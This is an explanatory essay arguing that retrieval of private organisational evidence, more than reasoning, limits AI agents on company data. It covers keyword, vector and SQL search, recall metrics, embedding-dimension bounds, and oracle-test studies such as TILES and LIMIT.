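# Why retrieval is the bottleneck for making AI agents work on private organisational data

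## What the claim says, and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that responds to a request by repeatedly calling tools, such as a search engine or a database, and reading the results until it finishes the task. Companies increasingly give agents work that depends on the company's own records. For example, a support manager might ask an agent which customers can claim a credit under their contracts for last month's outage, and how much the credits total. A credit is the discount a supplier owes when its service falls short of what the contract promises. Many of the people who build, study and sell such agents believe that retrieval, which means getting the evidence out of the company's stores and in front of the model, is harder than the reasoning that follows.

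No single store holds the answer. The evidence lies in at least five places.

| Where | What the agent needs from it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | When the outage began and ended, and which services failed | Document |
| Support tickets | Which customers lost service, and what they could not do | Mostly free text |
| Contracts | The promised level of service, the size of the credit, the exceptions | Document |
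| Customer records | Which customer holds which contract, on which plan | Table |
| Billing table | What each customer pays, from which the credit follows | Table |

A model cannot have learned any of this in training. Developers train models on text they can collect, which mostly leaves out private contracts and invoices, and the outage happened after training ended. A company could train a model on its own files, but the model would be out of date as soon as a new support ticket arrived.

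In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) asked agents a similar question about a fictional company whose records are generated by a program. The agents had to work out what credit the company owes a customer named Dovewood Analytics. The credit field in the sales system's contract record shows 0. But on a recorded call, a salesperson had promised five percentage points for every month of the contract in which the customer opened an urgent support ticket, up to fifteen. Four months qualified, so the cap applies and the right answer is 15%. An agent that stops at the contract record reports that the company owes nothing. To get the right answer, it has to find the promise in 23 calls with that customer, then use the tickets in a different system to count the qualifying months.

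### How an agent reaches company data

A model can work only with what is in its context window, the text it can take in at one time. This includes the request, the model's instructions, its earlier steps and any tool results. No window holds all of a company's mail, tickets and contracts, so an agent needs a way to select what goes in. The aim is to ground the answer, which means basing it on evidence from a named source that a reader can check, rather than on what the model remembers from training.

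The simplest way to ground an answer is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store and puts the results in the model's prompt before the model writes. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name, with a system that searched Wikipedia in 21 million pieces of 100 words each. Unlike plain RAG, an agent can read the results, notice that something is missing and search again.

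Documents, emails, chat and call transcripts are unstructured data, meaning text without fixed fields. Keyword search, one of the two main ways to search it, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Its standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight, so a match on an incident number counts for much more than a match on "service". It also adds less for each repetition of a word and lowers the scores of long documents. Keyword search misses relevant documents that share no words with the query, so a search for "outage" won't find a ticket that reads "nobody here can log in since nine".

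Vector search would probably find that ticket. An embedding model turns each piece of text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. The query gets an embedding too. In the system of Lewis and colleagues, a passage's score is the inner product of its embedding and the query's (multiply them number by number, then add up the results), and the passages with the highest scores go to the language model. Vector search is weak at exact matching, because two incident numbers that differ by one digit can have nearly the same embedding, and so can last year's contract and this year's.

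Hybrid search runs both methods and merges the rankings. Many systems then add reranking, in which a slower model reads the query alongside each shortlisted document and improves their order. Companies can add their own rules at this stage. Gradient Flow's *The Enterprise Search Reality Check*, a newsletter article that draws on interviews with founders and engineers, gives the example of a drug company that always places documents with regulatory approval above internal research notes.

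Tables are structured data, meaning records with fixed columns, and an agent usually queries them in SQL, a language for databases. For example, `SELECT SUM(monthly_fee) FROM billing WHERE plan = 'premium'` adds up the monthly fees of every customer on the premium plan. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) points out that the answer is a computed result, such as a count or a filtered table. No passage contains the total of the outage credits, so ranking passages cannot retrieve it.

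The hard part of using tables is knowing what they mean. Torres and Mills (2026), in *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension*, describe a company in which one department stores its customers under `buyer_id` and another under `customer_id`. An agent looking for the customers of both departments has to work out that the columns play the same role, then check which records refer to the same customer. *Your data agents need context*, from the venture capital firm a16z, describes a case where the finance team uses one revenue table while the data team has built others. A query on the wrong table still runs without an error. Some companies therefore keep a semantic layer, which is a maintained set of definitions of their tables, columns and metrics.

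Researchers usually score a document search by recall@k, the share of the needed documents that appear among the first k results. Suppose the credit question needs 40 documents and 30 of them are among the first 50 results. Recall@50 is then 0.75, and a total based on those 30 documents is probably wrong. Even a perfect search would have a recall@10 of only 0.25, because ten results can include at most 10 of the 40 documents.

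To compute recall, someone must first mark the needed documents, which are called the gold evidence. In an oracle test, the experimenter gives the gold evidence directly to the model, so any remaining failure cannot come from retrieval. But *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) warns that the "golden" documents in existing datasets vary a good deal in how much they reveal, and that some do not directly answer the question. An oracle test that uses weak gold evidence makes the model look worse than it is.

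### The argument

The argument that retrieval is the bottleneck has three steps. Useful work inside a company depends on private facts. The model does not have these facts, so the agent must retrieve them. An agent that reasons over only part of the evidence produces wrong answers that look right, and nobody catches them in time. Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps, so the argument depends mainly on the third.

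There is decent evidence for the claim. Joren and colleagues sorted test questions by whether the context was sufficient, meaning that a reader could give a plausible answer from it. The larger models of the time (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5) did very well with sufficient context. Without it, they often gave a wrong answer when they should have declined to answer. However, they were also right surprisingly often, in 35 to 62% of the cases with insufficient context. Those questions concerned public matters, where a model's general knowledge can fill in missing facts, but that knowledge is not much help with the terms of a private contract.

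The guessing may be only a habit that an instruction can break, as a small pilot in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) suggests. Mohammadi gave two small models three-part questions, with reference material that often covered only one or two of the parts. On the parts without material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 90%. When he added one instruction, to answer only from the material and admit any gap, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. The pilot has only 30 cases and one author, but the effect is far too large to be noise.

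The instruction works when the model can detect that evidence is missing, and in Mohammadi's test the question itself listed the parts. Evidence that comes close to the answer is harder to recognise as incomplete. *CLADE* (2026) compares pages that lack the answer entirely with pages that give only the general category it belongs to. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 83.8% of the time on the first kind of page and 55.3% on the second, and the other small models in the test also declined less often on the second.

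With company data, there may be no sign that a search missed something. Suppose 40 customers qualify for the outage credit and the agent's search finds 31. The agent adds up the 31 credits correctly and reports the sum. Nothing in those records shows that nine are missing, and telling the agent to use only the material it retrieved doesn't help, because it already did. *Reimagining Enterprise RAG for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in software documentation, where the search returns well-formed text on the right topic but from the wrong part of the system. The text has a high similarity score, and the agent continues reasoning from it.

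Newer models still have this problem. On the two hardest questions in the test by Gruenbaum and colleagues, the four strongest agents, which ran on Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, made fewer tool calls than on any of the other questions. They never declined to answer, and all their answers were wrong.

### One search step, or the whole of evidence gathering

"Retrieval" can mean either a search step or evidence gathering, and much of the disagreement about the bottleneck comes from confusing the two. A search step is one query to one source and the results it returns. Evidence gathering is the whole process of choosing sources, querying them and following links between them until the agent has everything it needs.

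An agent can get every search step right and still fail at gathering. In the Dovewood case, the agent's lookup in the contracts table returns exactly the record it asked for, but the agent never goes on to search the calls. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) names retrieval as the main bottleneck in its simulated software company. The paper defines the task as working out both what to search for and where, so its finding is about gathering.

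The two meanings call for different remedies. If single search steps fail, a company needs better indexes, embeddings and rerankers, which it can buy without changing the model. If the gathering fails, much of the fault lies with the model, which chose the sources, wrote the queries and decided when to stop. Calling that a retrieval problem "more than" a reasoning problem is partly a choice about how to classify the failure.

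The oracle test has the same ambiguity. A model given gold evidence doesn't have to search for records or judge which ones count. If three renewal offers look alike and the customer signed only one, an experimenter who supplies the signed offer has already done the difficult thinking. The gain in an oracle test therefore estimates the value of perfect gathering, and it overstates what a better search engine could deliver.

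### Three readings of the claim

The necessity reading says that an agent without company data fails at company work. It would be undermined if agents without access to the company's data stores did about as well as agents with access. That result is nearly impossible for the credit question, but quite possible for tasks that include all the facts they need, such as tidying up a paragraph or fixing a self-contained bug. The reading is true of a great deal of work, but it tells us little about what limits an agent that does have access.

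A stronger claim, the largest-loss reading, is that failing to find evidence causes more agent failures than any other fault. An oracle test checks this by giving the agent the gold evidence at the start. If an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks with its own search and 75 with the gold evidence, missing evidence accounts for 35 of the 60 failures, and the reading holds. If the gold evidence raised completions only to 50, most failures would have another source, and the reading would be wrong for that set of tasks. A different mix of tasks can reverse the result. Causes can also overlap, as when an agent misses two contracts and misreads a third, so that repairing either fault alone leaves the total wrong.

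The persistence reading is that better models alone will not remove the limit. To test it, one would run newer and newer models with the same search tools and data, and measure the gap between the agent's ordinary score and its score with gold evidence. If the gap shrank towards zero, the reading would be wrong. The two meanings of retrieval lead to different predictions here. A stronger model may well learn to check the call recordings, so poor gathering could fade with progress, but no model can read a file that nobody connected to the search tool.

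### Who makes the claim

Researchers who build tests and research systems, such as Choubey and colleagues, make this claim. Torres and Mills state it most concisely, writing that the bottleneck for organisations is "not obtaining a capable model, but exposing the relevant internal evidence to it". They work at permute.ai, and their paper presents a system for exposing that evidence.

Consultants make much the same claim in broader terms. The software consultancy Thoughtworks titled a 2026 article *Why context is the real bottleneck for AI agents*. In *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI*, Sadalage and Chandrasekaran (2026), two senior people at Thoughtworks, imagine a pricing agent that quotes $49.99 for a product whose price rose to $59.99 the day before, losing the company $10 on every sale. They argue that a human sales representative would have remembered the change and checked. The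 search step in this example succeeds, but the data store is out of date, so a better search engine would have fetched the same wrong price.

Some of the companies that make this claim find the bottleneck in the layer they sell. Box, which stores other companies' documents, puts it in access to company content in *Context* (2026). MongoDB's *The Bottleneck in Enterprise AI Isn't the Model. It's the Data* (2026) comes from a database company, and Lucidworks' *Enterprise Search Is Becoming the AI Infrastructure Layer for Modern Enterprises* comes from a maker of search software. *Retrieval to Reasoning*, an analyst report on the site of Elastic, another search company, makes a similar argument. Anderson (2026), in *Enterprise AI is drowning in data, but starving for context*, observes that Databricks, Snowflake and Glean also find the bottleneck in what they sell, and then recommends the approach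 of IBM, which published the piece. The claim may still be true, but agreement among these companies is weak evidence for it, and controlled tests should count for far more.

Some critics agree that company data is the problem but doubt that better search will solve it. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) argues that retrieval returns fragments, which the agent must piece together again at every step, so better retrieval raises the limit on what agents can do but doesn't remove it. It proposes keeping the company's knowledge in linked files that both people and agents read.

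### Other candidates for the bottleneck

Many practitioners surveyed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) said poor reliability holds agents back, but this is a symptom that could have several causes.

One candidate is action, since an agent may find every affected customer, compute the right total and then post a credit to the wrong account. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) argues that earlier tests on customer records mostly graded retrieval and answers, and paid little attention to whether the agent changed the records correctly and within policy. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) sorts failed attempts at business workflows by their most visible sign, and tool-use errors make up 79.9% of them on average. That category includes agents that failed to recover from an unsuccessful lookup, so some of these errors are retrieval failures, and the figure is weaker evidence against the largest-loss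 reading than it first appears.

Another is knowledge that nobody wrote down. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026) holds that most of what makes a firm effective is unwritten, such as how its negotiators close deals and which exceptions it quietly grants to which clients. *PRAXIS* (2026) reports a programming case in which the agent needed an unwritten rule between two software components. It found no hint that the rule existed, submitted its work with full confidence and failed every test. Search cannot find knowledge that isn't stored anywhere. The Dovewood promise is a borderline case, because no document contained it but a recording did. Once somebody writes such a rule down, finding it becomes a retrieval problem.

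The last candidate for the bottleneck is the company itself, where people have to change how they work before an agent is of much use. Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study that attributed failed AI projects more to poor integration into company workflows, and to a "learning gap" in both tools and organisations, than to the quality of the models. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) examines 51 successful deployments. According to The People Space's *What 51 real AI deployments reveal about where value actually comes from*, 77% of the hardest challenges in them were "invisible" costs, which include change management, process redesign and data quality. Someone who thinks retrieval is the bottleneck could fairly count part of that 77% as support.

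## Why missing evidence caps an agent's accuracy

A short formula separates what an agent loses by missing evidence from what it loses by misusing the evidence it has. Let r be the chance that the agent finds everything a task needs, a its accuracy when it does, and g its accuracy when it doesn't (g for guessing). Then

accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)·g

Suppose an agent finds all the evidence for half its tasks (r = 0.5), gets 95% of those right (a = 0.95), and gets 5% of the others right by luck (g = 0.05). Its accuracy is 0.475 + 0.025 = 0.50. If the model always used complete evidence correctly (a = 1), accuracy would rise only to 0.525, because the agent would still lack some of the evidence for the other half of its tasks. Perfect retrieval (r = 1) would raise accuracy to 0.95.

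Retrieval is the larger loss in this example, but other values of r, a and g can reverse that. Perfect retrieval would add (1 − r)(a − g) to accuracy, and perfect use of the evidence would add r(1 − a), so retrieval is the larger loss as long as r is below (a − g)/(1 − g). That threshold is about 0.95 in the example. It falls to 0.58 if the model gets only 60% of tasks right with complete evidence. A higher g also lowers it, because a model that can answer without the evidence gains less from finding it.

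Von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, fitted a model of this kind to 27 combinations of search method, small language model and public question set. They counted retrieval as successful only when the search returned every relevant passage, and tracked how often the model declined to answer. In a test on combustion science questions in *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation* (2026), the search found the right passage for 43.7% of the questions. Accuracy was about 70% on those and 50% on the rest. The table applies the formula to both sets of results, counting a refusal as a failure. The rows from *The RAT* all use vector search.

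| Test | r | a | g | Perfect retrieval adds | Perfect use adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.025 |
| Questions needing two Wikipedia passages, Gemma3 12B | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Claims to judge true or false, Gemma3 12B | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Real Google queries, Gemma3 12B | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Real Google queries, Apertus 8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
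| Combustion science | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Both models received the same search results on the Google queries, but retrieval caused the larger loss for Gemma3, while poor use of the evidence caused the larger loss for Apertus. The main source of loss can therefore change with the model even when the data and the search stay the same. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) reports a similar split among stronger agents that searched collections of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed mostly by reaching the wrong document (21.4% of all its answers). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 4.0% of its answers and more often misread the right page (8.6%).

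Private data should lower g, since the contracts aren't in any model's training data. *RARE* (2026) found that retrieval added only about 7 points on general Wikipedia questions, where the model already knew many of the answers. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports a much larger gap on 366 questions where some agents found the gold evidence and others didn't. Those that found it answered 73.8% correctly, and the others 2.2%. Those values put the crossover at about 0.73. Part of the gap exists because stronger agents are better overall, but finding more of the evidence accounted for over half of their advantage.

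### Several pieces of evidence

Most company questions need more than one fact, and r falls quickly as the number grows. If a task takes h independent search steps and each succeeds with chance p, then r = p^h. With four steps and p = 0.8, r is about 0.41. The outage question may need 40 contracts, and by the same formula an agent that finds each one 99% of the time finds all 40 only 67% of the time. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) calculates that steps with a 90% success rate all succeed 59% of the time over five steps and 35% over ten, and argues that long chains mostly amplify the errors of single steps and add no new kind of difficulty.

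Searching again improves these odds. With one retry, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The chance that all four steps succeed is then 0.96^4, or about 0.85. This is about double the earlier figure and takes at most one extra search per step.

But the agent retries only if it notices that a search failed. If it notices only half of its failed searches, each step has a 0.88 chance of succeeding, and all four have a 0.60 chance. If it notices none, the chance for all four stays at 0.41, however many retries the system allows. An empty result or an error message is easy to notice, but a plausible wrong document triggers no retry. For example, a search for a customer's contract might return last year's version, and the agent reads a credit rate in it and moves on.

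Models differ widely in how often they notice that evidence is missing. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested four open-weight models on passages that were on topic but lacked the answer. In three-quarters of the runs, the conversation also contained an earlier wrong answer. Gemma 4 declined to answer 57.8% of the time, while Nemotron 3 Nano gave a definite answer 98.6% of the time. When the passages came from documents that held part of the evidence, all four models declined less often, and Gemma's rate fell to 42.6%. The small models in *CLADE* showed the same pattern, which means an agent retries less often after a search that comes close to finding the answer.

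Confident errors also limit accuracy, even with unlimited retries. Suppose each round of searching ends in a right answer with chance c, in a wrong answer with chance w, and otherwise in another search. *SagaScale* (2026), a test that asks questions about full-length novels, shows that accuracy approaches c/(c + w) as the rounds continue. With c = 0.3 and w = 0.1 the ceiling is 0.75, and with w = 0.3 it is 0.5. Consistent with this, models that were seldom wrong when they chose to answer tended to do better as agents (a rank correlation of 0.6). They tended to do worse when they had a single search (−0.5), because a guess can only help when no further search is possible.

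### What a ranked list leaves out

If 40 tickets mention the outage, an agent can't count them from a list of ten results. A longer list would include more of them, but the agent doesn't know that there are 40, and a ranked list doesn't show where the relevant tickets end.

Longer result lists help less than one might expect. *QO-Bench* (2026) tests questions about events reported in articles. For questions about the overlap between two sets, the search had found only 24.9% of the needed articles even at 200 results, because it kept ranking more articles on events it had already found above the missing ones. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) found that longer lists raised recall but improved the accuracy of totals little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it by adding noise. When Pagadala and colleagues gave two search agents 20 results per query instead of five, recall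 rose by 8.6 points and accuracy by an estimated 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0).

A SQL query such as `SELECT COUNT(*)` checks every row, so it doesn't have this problem if a column records which tickets concern the outage. If that information is only in the free text, a person or a model has to read and label every candidate ticket first.

Ranked search is no better at proving that something doesn't exist. Vector search usually returns the nearest k documents even if none is relevant. Keyword search returns nothing when no document shares a word with the query, and a database query returns nothing when the filter is "Premium" but the table stores "PREM". To conclude that a customer has no special terms, an agent must know everywhere such terms could be stored and that its search would have found them there. Dovewood's credit field did contain a zero, but zero was the wrong answer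 for that customer.

### The limit on single-vector embeddings

Vector search also has a geometric limit. The document vectors are fixed, so which documents score highest depends only on the position of the query's single vector. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) examines how many different result sets such a system can produce.

Take n documents, and suppose that for every possible set of k of them, some query should return exactly that set. The number of such sets is written C(n, k); there are 1,035 pairs among 46 documents, for example. Suppose also that each set wins clearly, so that its lowest-scoring document beats every document outside it by at least 2γ, where γ is the margin. Now take two different sets S and T, with document i only in S and document j only in T. The query for S must score i above j by 2γ, and the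 query for T must do the reverse, which forces the two query vectors to lie at least 2γ apart. All query vectors have length one, so they sit on the surface of a sphere, and only so many points fit there at that spacing. If d is the dimension (how many numbers each vector contains), counting the points gives

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

For a million documents and a margin of 0.1, embeddings need at least 52 dimensions for sets of ten documents and at least 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

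The same team built a test called LIMIT around this idea. It has 50,000 short profiles of people and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct profiles. The correct profiles all come from a pool of 46 people, and the queries cover nearly every pair of them. A child with enough time could do the task, but embedding models did very badly.

| Method | Recall@2 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|
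| BM25 (keyword search) | 85.7% | 93.6% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (many vectors per document) | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| Promptriever (one vector, 4,096 dimensions) | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Embedding (one vector, 3,072 dimensions) | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 Embedding (one vector, 4,096 dimensions) | 0.8% | 4.8% |

Later papers accept the geometry but dispute that it explains these scores. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point out that vectors of 2k + 1 dimensions can always rank the k right documents first, which for LIMIT means five dimensions. However, this construction may leave only a tiny margin between the scores of the right documents and the rest. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, calculated the margin it guarantees, which for a corpus the size of LIMIT is about 10^−20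 and would be lost in a computer's rounding.

Bangachev and colleagues then showed that, for sets of k documents from a corpus of n, the best possible margin is about 1/(2√k), and reaching it takes a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(n/k). Because this number grows only logarithmically with corpus size, going from a million documents to a billion raises it by about 60% for sets of ten. This explains why around 1,000 dimensions can serve very large collections. The result also weakens the most alarming figure from Weller and colleagues, 3,296, which assumes a margin of 0.1. For sets of 1,000 documents, the best possible margin is about 0.016, however many dimensions are used.

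The difficulty seems to be mostly in learning to encode the query as the right vector. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) froze the document vectors of 20 public datasets and used the known answers to calculate the best possible vector for each test query. These ideal vectors reached a recall above 95% on nearly all the datasets, while the vectors that real models produced rarely passed 50% and often stayed below 25%. Further training didn't close the gap. On a set of reasoning-heavy questions, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model retrieved 98% of the right documents for its training queries but 25% for new ones.

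For someone running a company search system, this changes the explanation for search failures more than it changes the results. A larger embedding probably won't fix the failures, and nobody has yet shown a training method that reliably does.

Some queries are hard for single vectors in a way that training can't fix. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) studies queries with several conditions, each of which a document can satisfy in several ways, such as "premium or enterprise plan, and a ticket in June or July". It constructs cases where the dimension a single vector needs grows exponentially with the number of conditions, while a set of vectors per document needs only polynomial growth. On its shopping test of 50,000 products, multi-vector models still had roughly a twofold lead over single-vector models after both were fine-tuned.

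Several methods avoid the bound. BM25 in effect gives each word its own dimension, but its recall fell by more than 89% when Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items in a small version of LIMIT with synonyms. Multi-vector search keeps a vector for each word or word fragment and matches them one by one, which takes more storage and computing. A model that reads the query and the documents together also avoids the bound, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it had the 46 relevant profiles in its context. That works for reranking a shortlist but not for reading a whole company's files. SQL filters avoid the bound because they don't use vectors. An agent can also split a request into several searches and combine the results, since the bound applies to a single query.

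### Where the arithmetic is too simple

The formula for several steps assumes that they succeed or fail independently, and they don't. If four steps each succeed 80% of the time, the chance that all four succeed can be anywhere from 20%, when the failures never coincide, to 80%, when they always do. One missing permission that hides a whole folder makes several steps fail together. Some steps also depend on earlier ones. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes documents that matter only because the agent needs them to work out what to search for next, such as an incident report that names the service whose customers the agent must look up.

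Retries aren't independent either. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes an agent that reworded its query over twelve rounds and got only 28 different documents in 60 result slots. The figure of 0.85 for one retry per step is therefore optimistic.

Duplicated evidence makes a fact easier to find. If a fact appears in two places and the agent has an independent 80% chance of finding each, it finds at least one 96% of the time. A company's files often repeat a fact in an email, a slide and a ticket. But copies also crowd other evidence out of the results, and an outdated copy can seem plausible enough that the agent stops looking.

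The formula also counts every answer as right or wrong. A list of 31 of the 40 customers who can claim a credit is useful to a support manager who knows it is incomplete, but a total based on those 31 is wrong. Where partial answers have value, an agent that finds each item 80% of the time delivers about 80% of the value, so missing evidence reduces its usefulness far less than p^h implies.

The formula holds a and g fixed as r improves. In practice, the extra documents that raise r can distract the model and lower a, which may partly explain why Pagadala and colleagues saw so little gain from longer lists.

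The values of r, a and g for a real company have to be measured. An oracle test measures a. A run without access to the company's data gives only a rough estimate of g, because a model with misleading documents may do worse than a model with none. An ordinary run measures overall accuracy, and r is then (accuracy − g)/(a − g). For example, if an agent completes 40% of its tasks when it finds the evidence itself and 75% when given the gold evidence, and g is 5%, then r is 0.5.

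## Experiments that hand the model the evidence

An experimenter can measure how much missing evidence lowers a model's performance by keeping the model and the task fixed, changing only the evidence the model receives, and comparing the scores.

How to interpret the difference depends on what the model started with. If it had no company data, the experiment is evidence about the necessity reading. An oracle test starts from a model with its own search tools, so it is evidence about the largest-loss reading.

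### The same model with and without company knowledge

In *TILES*, Sriram, Nagrecha and Gao (2026) compared models with and without the knowledge of one real company. They did the work at Tessera Labs, which builds agents for overhauling business software. The tasks come from projects that move a company's records and custom programs to newer systems, mainly SAP, which many large companies use for finance, purchasing and stock.

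The 42 tasks cover seven areas, with six tasks in each, including reviewing custom code, matching fields across systems and preparing test data. One of the researchers and Tessera's specialists sorted the tasks by where the answer can come from. The table's two accuracy figures for public tasks are calculated from the published averages.

| Where the answer is | Example | Tasks | No context | With retrieval | Gain (points) |
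|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the customer's systems | How a field special to this customer maps between two of its systems | 14 | about 23% | about 87% | 64.3 |
| In public documentation | How SAP's standard sales-order tables relate | 17 | about 63% | about 81% | 18.1 |
| In the prompt (control tasks) | Cleaning malformed rows in a table the prompt supplies | 11 | about 96% | about 96% | 0.5 |

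Five models did every task five times in each of three configurations. In the first, the model received only the prompt and any attached material, such as the code to review. In the second, software searched the customer's whole knowledge base and put the 25 best-matching passages before the prompt. In the third, Tessera's agent searched one part of the same knowledge base and built its answer in several steps.

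Each task has a rubric that splits a correct answer into separate claims, and accuracy is the weighted share of claims that an answer gets right. Software checked the structured answers. For open-ended answers, three models from different providers, none of them among the five under test, voted on each claim. If the judges had just preferred longer answers, scores on the control tasks would have risen too.

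Across all 42 tasks, accuracy was 58.3% without context, 87.2% with retrieval and 84.9% with the agent. A large gain on the private tasks was expected, since the researchers defined them as tasks that nobody could answer without the customer's systems. The 18-point gain on public tasks is more informative, because the models did better when given the relevant pages even though they may well have read SAP's documentation in training.

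Context mattered more than the choice of model. Without it, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 65.9% and the worst, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 43.7%, a gap of 22 points. With retrieval, the gap shrank to 8 points and Haiku scored 81.9%, 16 points higher than Opus without context. Haiku gained the most because it started lowest. Each model closed between 62% and 74% of its distance to a perfect score.

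Retrieved context can also lower performance. On the six tasks about manufacturing data, none of which needed private knowledge, retrieval lowered Opus 4.8's score from 98.8% to 90.8% but raised the scores of the other four models. Sriram and colleagues think the passages distracted a model that already knew the answers, which is plausible but rests on six tasks. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports a similar drop on ServiceNow, a widely used platform for IT support. Access to the official documentation lowered a Claude Sonnet agent's success rate by 6.3%, and agents used much of their tool-call allowance on reading.

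Tessera's agent failed badly on three tasks in its first run, whichever model it used. Two of the tasks had no assigned part of the knowledge base, so the agent searched a default part. After Tessera assigned a part to each, scores rose from about 17% and 50% to between 95% and 100%. The third task was to review a custom program that writes stock movements into a table. After the upgrade, that table no longer accepts writes, and the data is lost without an error. The agent scored about 6% because a broad finance document ranked above the notes that explain the change. It scored about 72% once those notes had their own topic.

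These three cases are the study's clearest evidence that retrieval is the bottleneck. The knowledge was in the store throughout, but none of the five models compensated for a search in the wrong place. The agent's published average includes the repaired runs, so it somewhat overstates the agent's performance.

Part of the 64.3 points may come from the curation of the knowledge base rather than the search, because the experiment had no condition with uncurated files. People had curated the knowledge base so that each entry states one fact, when it applies and where it comes from, and few shared drives are organised that way. Every task came from a single customer. Tessera built the tasks, the rubrics and the system, and nobody else can repeat the test because the tasks contain the customer's data and can't be released. The result is more credible because different people wrote the knowledge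 base and the tasks, and because the company's own agent scored slightly below plain retrieval.

TILES strongly supports the claim that agents need retrieval. It gives weaker support to the claim that retrieval failures cause the largest loss in performance, because it has no condition in which the model receives exactly the right evidence. The 13 points still missing with retrieval could come from passages the search missed or passages the model misused. Missing context probably wasn't the main limit on custom SAP code, where retrieval raised scores only from 61.8% to 69.6%.

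### Oracle tests on collections of documents

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* tested six agents, all using open-weight models, on 830 hard research questions. The agents searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents, in which people had marked the gold documents for each question, and averaged 59.5% correct. GPT-4o, given the gold documents and no search tools, answered 87.5% correctly.

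GPT-4o did all the reading in the oracle condition, so the 28-point gap reflects differences between models as well as differences in evidence. Across agents, the gap ranges from 13.4 points for GLM 5.1, the strongest, to 49.5 points for gpt-oss-120b, the weakest. GLM 5.1's gap might be larger if a newer model than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, had read the same documents.

Wrong answers counted as retrieval failures if the agent had never retrieved a gold document, and otherwise as failures to use the evidence. Retrieval failures made up 52% to 64% of the errors for five of the six agents. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, failures to use the evidence were slightly more common.

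Two counting choices affect this result in opposite directions. An agent that found one of three gold documents counts as having found the evidence, which hides some retrieval failures. But runs that ended without an answer also count as errors. Tongyi DeepResearch ended 38% of its runs that way, mostly because the accumulated text had overfilled its context window. Without the unfinished runs, the share of retrieval failures drops from 57% to 39% for Tongyi and from 48% to 24% for Kimi, so retrieval failures dominate for at most four of the six agents.

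All six agents used the same search engine, but they found between 52% and 79% of the gold documents, so the difference must come from the queries the models wrote. In more than half of each agent's retrieval failures, the agent found no documents on the right topic. A better index would have helped in these cases only if it could make up for poor queries. When four of the agents were tested again on the live web, retrieval failures made up 68% to 88% of errors, though in that test a language model, rather than human labels, determined whether an agent had found enough evidence.

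*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model under two conditions on 50 questions about news stories. Each question needs two to four facts from different articles. In one condition, the model received the top ten passages from a vector search over 609 articles. In the other, it received every needed article in full, mixed with 20 others.

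| Model | Ten passages from search | Needed articles guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 78% |

The ten passages contained at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but every needed fact for only 19%. The models still scored 44% to 60%, so they must have answered many questions from partial evidence or by guessing. Banerjee and colleagues warn that whole articles also carry context that short passages lose, so the conditions differ in more than whether the evidence is present. A gap in scores remained even when the search returned 200 passages, about as much text as the articles. The exception was Sonnet 4.5, which scored 68% with either the passages or the articles when it didn't have to cite its evidence.

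*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* tested people as well as agents on MADQA, a set of questions about 800 public PDFs. Annotators who used the same keyword search as the agents answered 82.2% correctly, the same score as the best agent, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro. People given the pages containing the evidence answered 99.4% correctly.

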